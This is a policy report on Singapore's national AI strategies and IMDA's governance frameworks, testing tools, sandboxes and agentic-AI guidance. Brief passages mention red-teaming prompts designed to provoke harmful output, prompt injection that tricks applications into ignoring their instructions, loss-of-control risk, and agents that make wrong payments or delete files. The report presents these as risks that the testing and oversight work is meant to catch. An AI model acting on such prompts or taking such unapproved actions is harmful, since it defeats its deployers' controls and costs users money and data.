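# IMDA's AI governance work in Singapore's National AI Strategies of 2019 and 2023

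## What do Singapore's two AI strategies promise on governance?

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the public body that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries. Since 2019 it has also written voluntary guidance on how organisations should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and built tools for testing AI systems. Singapore published its first National AI Strategy in November 2019 and its second, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023, then refreshed the second in May 2026. In all three documents the government treats a "trusted environment" as a condition for using AI widely, and IMDA is responsible for much of the work of creating one.

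IMDA is a statutory board, which in Singapore is a public body that has its own Act of Parliament and operational autonomy but answers to a ministry. Its ministry is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), according to Lingua Sinica's *Infocomm Media Development Authority*, and was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until July 2024. IMDA's *Acts and Regulations* traces the authority's roles to an Act passed in August 2016. The Act merged the Info-communications Development Authority with the Media Development Authority, and MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Draft Info-Communications Media Development Authority (Amendment) Bill* (2025) calls the result "the single regulator and developer" for telecommunications and media. So IMDA writes AI guidance for companies and also has the job of helping many of them grow.

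The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) wrote the early AI frameworks with IMDA. The government set up the PDPC in January 2013 to administer and enforce the Personal Data Protection Act, and IMDA's *Personal Data Protection* describes it as part of IMDA. The AI frameworks are voluntary, unlike the data protection rules the PDPC enforces under the Act.

A national AI strategy is an even weaker instrument, because it binds no company and creates no offence. It states what a government wants from AI, where it plans to put money and effort, and what it expects its agencies to do. A ministry that fails to carry out an item faces political consequences.

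### The 2019 strategy

According to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), Heng Swee Keat, then Deputy Prime Minister, presented the first strategy at a technology conference on 13 November 2019. It centred on five National AI Projects: planning the movement of freight, running municipal services, predicting and managing chronic disease, adapting school lessons to each pupil, and clearing travellers at the border. The Singapore government's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also listed five "ecosystem enablers", or conditions that AI use depends on: partnership between researchers, industry and government; talent; data; a "progressive and trusted environment"; and international collaboration.

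Governance sits in the fourth enabler, next to something a newcomer might not expect there, namely patents. Key Thrust 4.2 offers AI companies a fast track to a patent within six months and a review of intellectual property law. Key Thrust 4.1 carries the title "Establish citizens' trust on the responsible use of AI", and under it the government made four commitments:

- to develop governance frameworks for particular sectors, including codes of practice and professional codes of conduct;
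- to collect technical solutions for explainable AI (methods that let people see why a model produced a given output), which companies can add to their own models;
- to develop training and certification in AI ethics and governance for professionals, with a committee of the Singapore Computer Society in charge;
- to publish guides with which organisations can assess their own processes against the Model AI Governance Framework.

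The last of these refers to guidance that already existed. IMDA and PDPC had published the Model Framework in January 2019, ten months before the strategy, and an industry-led Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data was already at work. The strategy therefore mostly continued an existing governance programme.

None of the four commitments has a date or a numerical target, although in the same document the Singapore government planned to train 25,000 professionals in basic AI coding and implementation by 2025. The commitments offer help to organisations that want to govern their AI well, but they don't require companies to do anything.

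Under Key Thrust 4.1, the government also wanted sociologists, ethicists, economists and lawyers to join engineers in studying AI's systemic risks and long-term effects. It cited a five-year, S$4.5 million research programme at Singapore Management University, whose agenda included public attitudes to AI. Under the fifth enabler, the government promised to help set international standards through bodies such as the OECD and the International Organisation for Standardisation.

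### NAIS 2.0

By 2023, generative AI had changed the discussion. The introduction to the second strategy, which Singapore's contact point supplied to the OECD's policy database as *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), cites growing concern over safety and security, from attacks on AI models to the inscrutability of large language models. It also announces three shifts from 2019. Singapore would treat AI as a necessity rather than an opportunity, and its ambition would be global rather than local. The government would also move "from projects to systems", working on people, infrastructure and institutions together because flagship projects alone could not spread AI through the economy.

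Lawrence Wong, then Deputy Prime Minister and now Prime Minister, launched the second strategy on 4 December 2023. It sets out 15 actions, grouped under 10 enablers and three systems. The first system, Activity Drivers, covers industry, government and research. People & Communities covers talent, capabilities and "placemaking", which means creating a physical home for the AI community. Infrastructure & Environment covers computing power, data, the trusted environment and Singapore's international role. MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) gives the actions a horizon of three to five years, so the period ends between December 2026 and December 2028.

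The Singapore government's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) describes the ultimate aim as a "trusted environment", which it defines as one where people who deal with AI "can have the confidence that their interests are protected". This definition works only if people's confidence rests on actual protection.

NAIS 2.0 lists a wide range of risks for a document mostly about growth. They range from the quality and fair use of models to "loss of control and existential risks". These last two refer to AI that people can no longer direct or stop, and to threats to humanity's survival. The government took no position on them, writing that it was open to all perspectives, and named two priorities "for a start". One is to make AI systems reliable, free of bias and aligned with appropriate human and cultural values. The other is to keep people from misusing AI for scams, cyber-attacks and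 disinformation, and to secure models against attack. No action in NAIS 2.0 addresses loss of control by name; the closest is a line on alignment research in Action 13.

Action 13, "Ensure fit-for-purpose regulatory environment for AI", is the main governance promise, and most of IMDA's AI work since 2023 can be compared with it. The action has five parts.

The government would first regularly review two of its frameworks, the Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify (IMDA's testing framework and toolkit), so that they reflect developments such as generative AI. It also wanted clear responsibilities for each actor in the AI supply chain, so that companies that build models and companies that put them into products would each know what they are responsible for. The text calls all this "baseline guidance".

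The government also promised research and development with partners, "particularly around alignment and evaluations", to turn guidelines into technical standards, tools and services that people can apply. The supports it listed for this included regulatory sandboxes (where companies try out a technology under a regulator's supervision), trials of watermarks for AI output, and model cards (short documents describing a model and its limits). It also wanted a domestic testing, inspection and certification industry, treating assurance as a business that Singapore could be good at. This idea returns in a larger form in 2026.

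In the part on regulation, the government promised "risk-based, tiered" interventions fitted to particular sectors and uses. It gave the example that AI that improves a video game and AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire call for different risk thresholds. Since this approach leaves much to sector regulators, the government also promised them a common platform to coordinate and share practices.

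One line covers legislation: "Consider updates to broader standards and laws to support effective AI use." This commits Singapore only to considering updates, and any new law would be meant to support AI use. The fifth part commits Singapore to contribute to international discussion of AI governance.

Wong (2023) explained this light touch in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*. Governments had left social media alone, he said, and "now, everyone is paying the price". But he also thought strict rules would be a mistake at this stage, because AI is very general and regulators cannot foresee its uses. For example, he expected that requiring developers to prove their systems will cause no harm before they can get a licence would stifle innovation. That is the most extreme form of licensing, and his argument is weaker against milder duties, such as compulsory testing for a few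 high-risk uses, which Action 13 leaves room for.

Action 14 of the 2023 strategy, "Raise security and resilience baseline for AI", covers everyone who owns a system that uses AI. The Singapore government promised that in the short term it would update its cybersecurity toolkits with advisories and guidelines on AI. In the longer term it would develop security standards, write technical guidelines with the private sector and organise joint red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The 2019 strategy had no such item under its trust enabler.

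Action 15 promises to make Singapore "an ambitious and pragmatic international partner on AI innovation and governance", partly through bilateral partnerships that "start small and move quickly". On governance, the government aims to persuade other countries to adopt "practical and risk-based approaches", and it cites its frameworks and open-source testing toolkits, including AI Verify, as proof of its own work. IMDA's tools are therefore meant for foreign governments as well as companies in Singapore. The government also promises to help build AI capacity in the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes.

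### The 2026 update

Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the update on 20 May 2026. It keeps the 10 enablers, renames placemaking, and gives each enabler a "refreshed priority". The priority for the trusted environment is to "enable trusted AI adoption through sustained governance and stronger societal assurance."

Many of the following plans continue Action 13. The government would keep updating its frameworks, deepen risk management in healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure, and assess whether Singapore needs a cross-sector AI law. The 2023 plan for a domestic testing industry has become a plan to make Singapore "a regional hub for AI testing and assurance".

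The 2023 strategy adds the heading "Societal confidence", which covers research on online harms, help for people to guard against scams and misinformation, and support for workers whose jobs AI changes. Little of this is AI governance in IMDA's earlier sense, which concerned whether companies had tested and documented their systems. Someone may accept that a bank's chatbot is well tested and still distrust AI because of a deepfake scam or a lost job, and a framework for companies does not address that distrust. The 2019 vision had already based Singaporeans' trust on "a clear awareness of both the benefits and implications" of the technology.

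| | 2019 strategy | NAIS 2.0 (2023) | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Citizens' trust in responsible use of AI | Confidence that people's interests are protected | "Trusted AI adoption" and "societal confidence" |
| Frameworks | Sector frameworks; guides to self-assessment | Regular updates to the Model Framework and AI Verify; risk tiers | "Layered" governance; deeper risk management by sector |
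| Testing | Technical solutions for explainable AI | Standards, sandboxes, a domestic testing industry | A regional hub for testing and assurance |
| Security | No separate commitment under the trust enabler | A security baseline for all owners of AI systems | Research on AI safety and security |
| Law | Review of intellectual property law | "Consider updates" to standards and laws | Assess the need for a law across sectors |
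| Abroad | Help set global standards | Promote practical, risk-based approaches | Practical help for the region; ASEAN chair in 2027 |

### Why the government wants trust

All three documents argue that AI brings large benefits only if many people and firms use it, that they will use it only if they trust it, and that good governance earns that trust. On this argument, good governance is part of growth policy. The fourth enabler in the 2019 strategy was meant to "strengthen trust in AI technologies to enable an environment for test-bedding", development and deployment. The 2023 strategy states that "Trust and safety underwrite confidence in Singapore's AI landscape." The 2026 wording puts "trusted" and "adoption" in a single phrase, and in its *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), MDDI expects governance and societal assurance, together with training, to "help our people and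 businesses use AI with greater confidence".

The idea that data protection helps the economy by building trust predates the AI strategies. PDPC's *About Us* describes the commission's mission as data protection that fosters "an environment of trust among businesses and consumers" and so contributes to the economy.

Finance provided some evidence for the argument in 2019. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, had issued principles for the responsible use of AI in 2018. The strategy reports that financial firms found them hard to put into practice and that this difficulty had held back their use of AI. The regulator responded with a set of tools for checking models against the principles. But these firms hesitated because they did not know how to comply, so their case does not show whether ordinary people use AI more when companies follow a voluntary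 framework.

Trust is also a selling point in these documents. Under NAIS 2.0, a trusted environment would help make Singapore a "preferred site" for developing and deploying AI. Tech Edition's *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance* reports that at the 2026 launch, Teo listed the country's "track record for trusted technology adoption" among its attractions. This appeal is aimed at investors and foreign companies. The things that reassure them, such as predictable rules and a quick path to market, may not reassure a patient or a job applicant.

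If governance exists to make adoption possible, a safeguard that slows adoption needs a separate justification, and the documents offer two. In 2019 the government wanted to guard against a "dilution" of people's and institutions' responsibilities towards one another as machines took over more decisions, and Wong wanted guard rails so that experiments would not cause systemic risks. Neither reason depends on whether people adopt AI. Teo argued in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that if "we want to see wide adoption in our region", governments must know how to reduce the risks. She also warned that badly targeted rules could amount to "a false promise to our citizens". Voluntary frameworks carry the same risk, since they too can raise people's confidence without protecting them any better.

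## Who sets policy, who coordinates and who writes the frameworks?

The government made these promises, and several bodies share the work of keeping them. IMDA writes the frameworks and tests for companies. Other bodies set AI policy, propose laws and coordinate the strategy. The government has reorganised these other bodies several times since 2017, while IMDA has answered to the same ministry throughout.

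### Reorganisations since 2017

Singapore launched Smart Nation, its programme for spreading digital technology through public services and the economy, in late 2014. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017), the government brought this work under the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group on 1 May 2017. The group consisted of a new Smart Nation and Digital Government Office and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), a statutory board that builds digital services for the public sector. The office took in staff from the Ministry of Finance, the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI, now MDDI) and a unit already in the Prime Minister's Office. GovTech moved from MCI to the Prime Minister's Office.

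IMDA, which dealt with the technology industry, stayed under MCI, so it now answered to a different part of the government from GovTech, which built technology for the government. Two ministers linked the agencies. Yaacob Ibrahim, who ran MCI, kept charge of IMDA and became deputy chairman of the ministerial committee over the new group. Janil Puthucheary took charge of GovTech and had to coordinate its strategy with IMDA's industry development work.

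By November 2019 the government had also set up a National AI Office inside the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office. Its jobs under the first strategy were to set the national agenda for AI and to carry out the strategy with researchers and industry. IMDA, the agency behind the Model Framework, kept its existing reporting line and so stayed outside the new office's chain of command.

The largest reorganisation came in 2023. In September, MCI (2023) announced that the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group would merge with MCI's digital development functions. The enlarged Smart Nation Group would be part of the Prime Minister's Office, and MCI would administer it from 23 October. MCI stated that the status and structures of the statutory boards "remain unchanged", and it made no change to appointments at IMDA. The merger could have moved IMDA because MCI's digital work included the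 digital economy and the regulation of data and digital infrastructure. Josephine Teo remained both the minister for MCI and the minister in charge of Smart Nation.

IMDA's parent ministry, MCI, was renamed MDDI on 8 July 2024. In *Renaming of MCI to MDDI a 'meaningful & timely move'*, Chua (2024) reports that Teo attributed the change to the ministry's "broader digital portfolio", which now included the digitalisation of government services.

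Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced the National AI Council in his February 2026 Budget speech. *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (Singapore Budget, 2026) describes it as an inter-ministerial committee, so it is above the ministries without replacing any of them. IMDA still answers to MDDI, whose minister sits on the council.

The Council was a change of approach. In September 2025 a Member of Parliament asked whether the government planned a national AI task force to create solutions for industry. MDDI (2025) replied that NAIS 2.0 "does not presume that a centralised entity is best suited for this purpose". Less than five months later Wong announced a central body. The Council differs slightly from the body MDDI had argued against, because it commissions and steers projects and leaves others to build them, but AI policy now has much more direction from the top than it had in 2025.

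### The National AI Council

Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) lists seven members. Wong is in the chair, and the others are:

- Gan Kim Yong, Deputy Prime Minister;
- Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health;
- Josephine Teo, Minister for Digital Development and Information;
- Tan See Leng, Minister for Manpower;
- Chee Hong Tat, Minister for National Development;
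- Jeffrey Siow, Acting Minister for Transport.

The Council's three functions are to give strategic direction to the National AI Strategy, commission "AI Missions" in priority sectors, and unlock "regulations and resources" to speed up the development and use of AI. The missions are programmes to transform manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare with AI. This written remit is mostly about growth. It mentions regulation only as something that might hold AI back, and none of the functions concerns safeguards. However, Wong did present the missions as a way to develop AI responsibly and safely, and a council of senior ministers can take up any subject.

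The government has not said publicly who runs the Council's secretariat. Neither the Budget announcement nor Smart Nation's official web page on the strategy, *National AI Strategy*, names a secretariat. The National AI Group, which drives NAIS 2.0, would be the natural choice.

### Where the Smart Nation Group sits

Official descriptions differ on whether the Smart Nation Group belongs to the Prime Minister's Office or to MDDI. Before MCI was renamed MDDI, the Smart Nation Group described itself as part of the Prime Minister's Office and administered by MCI. MDDI's recruitment notice *Assistant Director/ Senior Manager / Manager, National AI Group (Government)* also describes it as part of the Prime Minister's Office, now administered by MDDI, and places the National AI Group inside the Smart Nation Group.

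The Singapore Government Directory's *National AI Group* page lists the group as a department of MDDI, headed by He Ruimin, the Government Chief AI Officer. In *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), the ministry names itself as one of three bodies behind AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, and adds that it formerly acted "through the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office".

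The group probably belongs formally to the Prime Minister's Office, while MDDI runs it from day to day. This would reconcile the descriptions, and neither the directory nor the 2026 notice records a transfer. However, the recruitment notice is undated and the most recent official text does not mention the Prime Minister's Office, so the formal link may have lapsed. For most purposes, the group now works as part of MDDI.

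### The division of labour today

The Council gives direction, and MDDI and its minister turn it into policy. MDDI also answers in Parliament for AI regulation and would probably sponsor any AI bill. Changes to IMDA's own Act also go through the ministry, which ran the 2025 consultation on amending it.

The National AI Group drives implementation of NAIS 2.0 with agencies, companies and researchers. According to MDDI's recruitment notice, the group's staff also write governance standards for AI in the public sector. IMDA writes frameworks and tests for companies, and it backs AI Singapore together with MDDI and the National Research Foundation. GovTech builds technology for the government. According to the Singapore government's 2026 update, GovTech built a machine-learning tool that helps the police find and block scam sites, and it helped build a chatbot that guides citizens to public services.

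IMDA writes its frameworks for companies, and the government has separate guidance for its own AI, so a bank's chatbot and a government chatbot come under guidance from different sources. The 2026 update mentions a refreshed policy on generative AI for public officers, with stricter expectations on data security, accountability and oversight where the risk is higher.

The strategies give IMDA little credit. The governance chapter of the 2019 strategy attributes the Model Framework to "Singapore" and names IMDA only as a supporter of university research. In Action 13 of NAIS 2.0, the Singapore government treats the Model Framework and AI Verify as its own frameworks to review. The 2026 update, like the 2019 strategy, credits the country, stating that "Singapore developed" the versions for generative and agentic AI (AI that plans and takes actions with some autonomy).

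Other official documents are more specific. IMDA's *Singapore wins WSIS award for AI governance and ethics initiatives* (2019) lists the Model Framework among the initiatives IMDA had announced with AI Singapore. When a Member of Parliament asked in July 2023 whether the government would study a new body to regulate AI, MCI (2023) pointed to existing bodies, crediting the Model Framework to PDPC and AI Verify to IMDA. PDPC is part of IMDA, so both attributions lead to the same organisation. But the strategies alone do not make clear which agency is supposed to keep the frameworks up to date.

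### Other bodies that share the work

Among the sector regulators that NAIS 2.0 relies on, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone furthest in governing AI. Its 2018 principles cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). MCI told Parliament that PDPC worked with MAS to keep such sector guidance in line with the Model Framework. In 2025 MAS consulted on Guidelines on AI Risk Management, and it has developed an accompanying toolkit with the industry.

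The Ministry of Health and the Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medicines and medical devices, updated their AI in Healthcare Guidelines in 2026.

The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) handles the security work in Action 14 of NAIS 2.0. It published its Guidelines on Securing AI Systems in October 2024 and has since put an addendum on agentic AI out for public consultation. These documents address the short-term part of Action 14. In 2025 the government also launched an Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which covers the safety and security of agents.

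Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, one of several government-backed bodies around the world that study and test the risks of advanced AI. Its role in the strategy is unclear. MARKETECH APAC's *Singapore unveils world first framework to govern agentic AI deployment* mentions it as a channel for international collaboration. The government's 2026 chapter on the trusted environment attributes no guideline or tool to it, so companies looking for guidance would have little reason to start there. The chapter on international work refers only to cooperation with "other AI Safety Institutes".

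Under Action 13, the government promised regulators a common platform to keep the guidance from these many bodies consistent. There is no public sign that the platform exists. The 2026 update reports progress on the trusted environment since 2023 without mentioning it, and calls instead for collaboration "across the whole of government". In July, MDDI (2026) explained how the government decides whether to regulate AI. It described existing laws and sector guidelines but did not mention a platform either.

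Regulators may well coordinate in private, as PDPC and MAS did over FEAT. The Council could also do some of the coordination, because it brings together the ministers for health, transport and digital policy, and Gan chairs MAS. But its ministers meet to launch missions, which is a poor substitute for having officials compare drafts. Without a public platform, companies have no single place to check how the documents fit together.

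### An example: a bank deploys an AI agent

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent that pays customers' bills and moves money between their accounts when they ask it to in a chat window. At least four agencies have published something relevant to the project.

| Step | Main documents | Do they bind the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the project and decide who answers for it | MAS's FEAT principles and its proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management; IMDA's framework for agentic AI | No |
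| Give the agent access to customers' data | Personal Data Protection Act; PDPC's guidelines on personal data in AI systems | The Act binds; the guidelines explain how it applies |
| Secure the agent against attack | CSA's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems and draft addendum on agentic AI | No |
| Test it before launch | IMDA's AI Verify framework and its Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models | No |
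| Tell customers what the chatbot can and cannot do | IMDA's Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots | No |

At the approval stage the bank would turn to MAS first. MCI has described IMDA's frameworks as a "useful baseline" and MAS's principles as the guidance for financial institutions. MAS's guidelines are not law, but MAS supervises the bank and considers how well the bank follows them when judging its risk. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to follow MAS's guidelines than a shop has to follow IMDA's frameworks. In July 2026 MDDI said only that MAS "has consulted" on the newer risk management guidelines, so they may not yet be final.

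IMDA's framework for agentic AI adds detail that the FEAT principles of 2018 could not have included. Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework* reports that it covers agents that a company builds or buys, and holds humans ultimately accountable for what the agents do. The bank would therefore still be responsible if it bought the agent from a software firm. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in August that the framework calls for designated oversight roles and for controls that match the agent's risks and autonomy.

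The Personal Data Protection Act applies at the data stage regardless of any AI guidance. MDDI (2025) lists it among the broad laws that already cover many AI risks. The bank must also obey ordinary banking rules, even when software makes the payment. If it used a second agent to screen job applicants, the Workplace Fairness Act, once in force, would require fair and merit-based decisions.

The bank has the most freedom over testing and disclosure. It could skip AI Verify and launch the agent without breaking any AI rule. MDDI calls the chatbot guidelines a "voluntary baseline" for explaining a chatbot's capabilities, limits and safeguards. A cautious bank would probably test and disclose anyway, to satisfy MAS and protect its reputation. A smaller company in a sector with a less active regulator has less reason to do so.

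It is less clear what happens if the agent pays the wrong person. Cai Yinzhou, a Member of Parliament, asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy such systems. MDDI's August reply described what the framework expects of them but named no legal standard. A customer who lost money would have to rely on the contract with the bank and on general law, and a court might or might not treat IMDA's framework as evidence of what a careful bank does.

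Members of Parliament asked in May, July and August 2026 when guidance of this kind would become compulsory. In its July reply, MDDI said the need for regulation depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm could follow and whether existing measures work. It set no threshold and did not commit to requiring human oversight of automated decisions. It also said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for later policy. This suggests that some of the "No" entries in the table could change.

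For payment agents, the change may come through finance. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance* (Low, 2026) reports that in November Gan named safe agentic transactions as one of three AI missions for the sector. The plan is for banks, technology companies, researchers and public agencies to test solutions against global standards, then deploy the successful ones more widely.

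## How do IMDA's frameworks and tests carry out the strategies?

IMDA released AI Verify about a year and a half before NAIS 2.0, the first strategy to cite it. The Model Framework also predates the strategy that first cited it. The frameworks for generative and agentic AI and most of the work on testing came after December 2023, so they are better evidence of what the second strategy led to.

### The Model Framework and its self-assessment guide

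IMDA and PDPC published the first edition of the Model Framework on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020. They wrote it for private organisations that deploy AI, whatever their sector or technology. It rests on two principles, which IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore* summarises: decisions made by AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. The guidance covers four areas:

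- internal governance, which includes clear roles, procedures for managing risk and staff training;
- the level of human involvement in decisions that use AI;
- operations, such as reducing bias in data and models and retuning models regularly;
- communication with users and other people the system affects, including ways for them to give feedback.

In the second area, a company estimates how likely its system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. It then chooses one of three levels of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", the AI makes recommendations and a person decides. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while a person monitors it and can take over. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone. An online shop can let software recommend groceries without supervision because a bad recommendation does little harm, whereas a doctor who uses AI to look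 for possible diagnoses should make the final decision. The company makes these estimates itself, so if it underestimates the harm, it will choose too little oversight.

The 2019 strategy promised guides that organisations could use to check themselves against the framework. IMDA and PDPC released one in January 2020, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO). They produced it with a World Economic Forum centre, and more than 60 organisations contributed. It appeared only two months after the strategy, so the work was probably well advanced when the government made the promise. Two accompanying volumes of use cases describe how organisations such as DBS Bank, HSBC and Google applied the framework. The cases are useful models for other companies, but they cover only organisations that were willing to be featured.

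### AI Verify

AI Verify is more demanding than ISAGO because companies have to produce evidence and run tests. IMDA released it in May 2022 for an international pilot, and more than 50 companies took part, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM. IMDA made the software open source in 2023.

The framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and a combined principle on inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment. Process checks cover all of them. In each one, the company states whether it has taken a specific step, such as assigning responsibility for the system, and points to documents that prove it.

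The original toolkit has technical tests for only three of the principles. For a model that shortlists job applicants, the fairness test compares results for different groups, such as men and women. The robustness test changes the input data slightly to see whether the results stay similar. The explainability test estimates how much each piece of information about an applicant contributed to the outcome. Of IMDA's work, this last test comes closest to fulfilling the 2019 promise to collect technical solutions for explainable AI, because the toolkit packages existing open-source methods that companies can apply to their own models.

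The software then compiles the answers and test results into a report. IMDA sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The company can run the software on its own computers and decide who sees the report. A customer who receives the report learns what the company checked, but has to judge whether the results are good enough. For the eight principles without a technical test, the customer also depends on the company's documents, which may describe an oversight procedure that staff ignore.

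The first version could test models that classify things or predict numbers, but not chatbots. Smart Nation notes that the testing framework now includes considerations for generative AI applications, one of the updates that Action 13 called for.

### The frameworks for generative and agentic AI

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) with IMDA on 30 May 2024. It extends the 2020 edition and has nine dimensions:

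1. Accountability: dividing responsibility among the companies that develop a model, build an application on it and host it.
2. Data: ensuring the quality of training data and dealing with disputed material, such as personal data and copyrighted works.
3. Trusted development and deployment: following basic safety practices, evaluating models and disclosing the results.
4. Incident reporting: setting up channels through which companies learn of failures, report them and fix them.
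5. Testing and assurance: using independent testers and developing common standards for them.
6. Security: protecting against new kinds of attack on generative models.
7. Content provenance: showing where content came from, for example through watermarks.
8. Safety and alignment research: improving methods for keeping models in line with human intentions.
9. AI for public good: widening access to AI, improving public services and helping workers adapt.

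The first dimension responds to the commitment in Action 13 to clear responsibilities along the AI supply chain. IMDA and the Foundation based their approach on cloud computing, where the provider and the customer agree in advance which parts of security each will handle. If a retailer's chatbot leaks customers' details, such an agreement would help settle whether the retailer or the model's developer should have prevented it. But the framework leaves companies to divide the responsibilities themselves, and a small retailer has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer.

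The 2019 framework was written for companies. Several of the 2024 framework's nine dimensions also need action from governments and researchers, because a company can't create a national system for reporting incidents or a global testing standard. The 2024 framework therefore describes the policy problems better than its predecessor, but is less practical as a guide for businesses.

In January 2026, IMDA again issued guidance for organisations, this time in its framework for agentic AI. An agent can act on a model's mistake, for example by making a wrong payment or deleting a file, so the framework concentrates on limiting what the agent can do. It advises organisations to first choose suitable tasks and restrict the agent's access to tools and data. They should also name who is accountable and decide which actions need human approval. The framework also calls for testing the agent before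 launch, monitoring it afterwards, and giving users the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

For the bank's payment agent, this could mean a spending limit, a list of approved payees and a request for the customer's consent before any unusual transfer. Approvals protect the customer only if people read what they approve, so IMDA also advises organisations to watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has worked well before.

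IMDA updated the agentic framework in May 2026, four months after launching it. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), the new version adds best practices and case studies from companies including PwC, Workday and Tencent. A separate case study applies the framework to OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. A discussion paper issued at the same time covers issues a legal working group raised about liability for agents under existing law.

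### From guidelines to tools, services and standards

In Action 13 the government promised to turn guidelines into "technical standards, tools, and services". IMDA has done more on this than on any other part of the action, and it started before the strategy came out. Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset Singapore* dates the launch of the AI Verify Foundation to 7 June 2023. On 31 October, five weeks before NAIS 2.0, IMDA and the Foundation opened a first sandbox for evaluating generative AI and published a draft catalogue alongside it.

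The Foundation is meant to get developers around the world to build testing tools together. In July 2025 it had nine premier members and more than 180 general members, and the Singapore government counted more than 250 corporate members in May 2026. The premier members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which sell AI, and Resaro, which tests it. They bring expertise that IMDA would struggle to hire, but they have a commercial interest in which tests become standard.

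#### Project Moonshot

Project Moonshot, which the Foundation released in 2024, is a free toolkit for testing large language models and the applications built on them. It combines benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, the software gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers, so that a company can compare models or versions. In red teaming, testers use prompts designed to provoke harmful or false output. Red teaming is harder to repeat than benchmarking, but it can find failures that the benchmarks don't cover.

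#### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A good score for a model doesn't show that an application built on it is reliable. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons. The acceptable error rate depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. An application also connects the model to an organisation's data and processes, which adds places where it can fail.

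In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation therefore launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations already using generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that human experts proved essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. If testing every application requires experts who know both AI and the field in question, small companies will find it expensive even if the software is free.

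#### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies.

AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* requires the testing firm to carry out the tests, either in its own software environment or the deployer's. IMDA and the Foundation's role in the AIVF Sandbox is to introduce testing firms to deployers and provide guidance, whereas in the regulatory sandboxes that Action 13 mentions, a regulator supervises the trial. IMDA and the Foundation want to make testing easier for companies that deploy AI, gather material for future standards, and help a market for AI assurance grow.

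In a recent case from the sandbox, the specialist firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot at Changi General Hospital. Junior doctors can ask it about diagnosis, treatment protocols and medication doses, and it draws on the guidelines of SingHealth, the hospital's public healthcare group. Testers in the sandbox work from the AI Verify framework and IMDA's Starter Kit. An obvious check for such a chatbot is to ask questions that the guidelines answer and have clinicians compare the replies with the text, since an invented dose could injure a patient.

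In its account of the case, the Foundation does not give an error rate or mention whether the hospital changed the chatbot afterwards. The sandbox's rules keep test results confidential to the deployer and the tester, but the Foundation publishes case studies with approaches, findings and lessons that other hospitals can learn from. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that the figure of 30 applications measures how much testing took place, not how many applications did well.

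#### The Starter Kit

IMDA and the Foundation used lessons from the pilot and the sandbox to write the Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. They consulted on a draft in 2025 and finalised the kit in 2026. The draft focused on four risks: false answers, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and prompts that trick the application into ignoring its instructions. A company uses the voluntary kit to decide which risks matter for its application and how to test for them. The kit supplies much of the practical detail that the generative AI framework left out.

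#### A standard and accredited testers

Singapore is also helping to develop ISO/IEC 42119-8, which the government expects to be the first global standard for testing generative AI systems. Once it is finished, a buyer in one country could require a supplier in another to test a system under the standard, and both would know what the test involved. The standard would also be voluntary unless a contract or law required it.

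Action 13 also promised to develop a domestic testing, inspection and certification sector. On 18 May 2026 Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, under which testing firms can have their competence recognised. Six organisations had shown interest by then: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. The programme addresses a weakness in voluntary assurance, because a company that buys a test often can't judge whether the tester is competent. However, it does not certify AI systems, so an application tested by an accredited firm may still have done badly.

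### New guidance for users and professionals

Most of IMDA's earlier outputs were for organisations. Two of the newest are meant to help members of the public directly, which fits the "societal confidence" part of the 2026 update.

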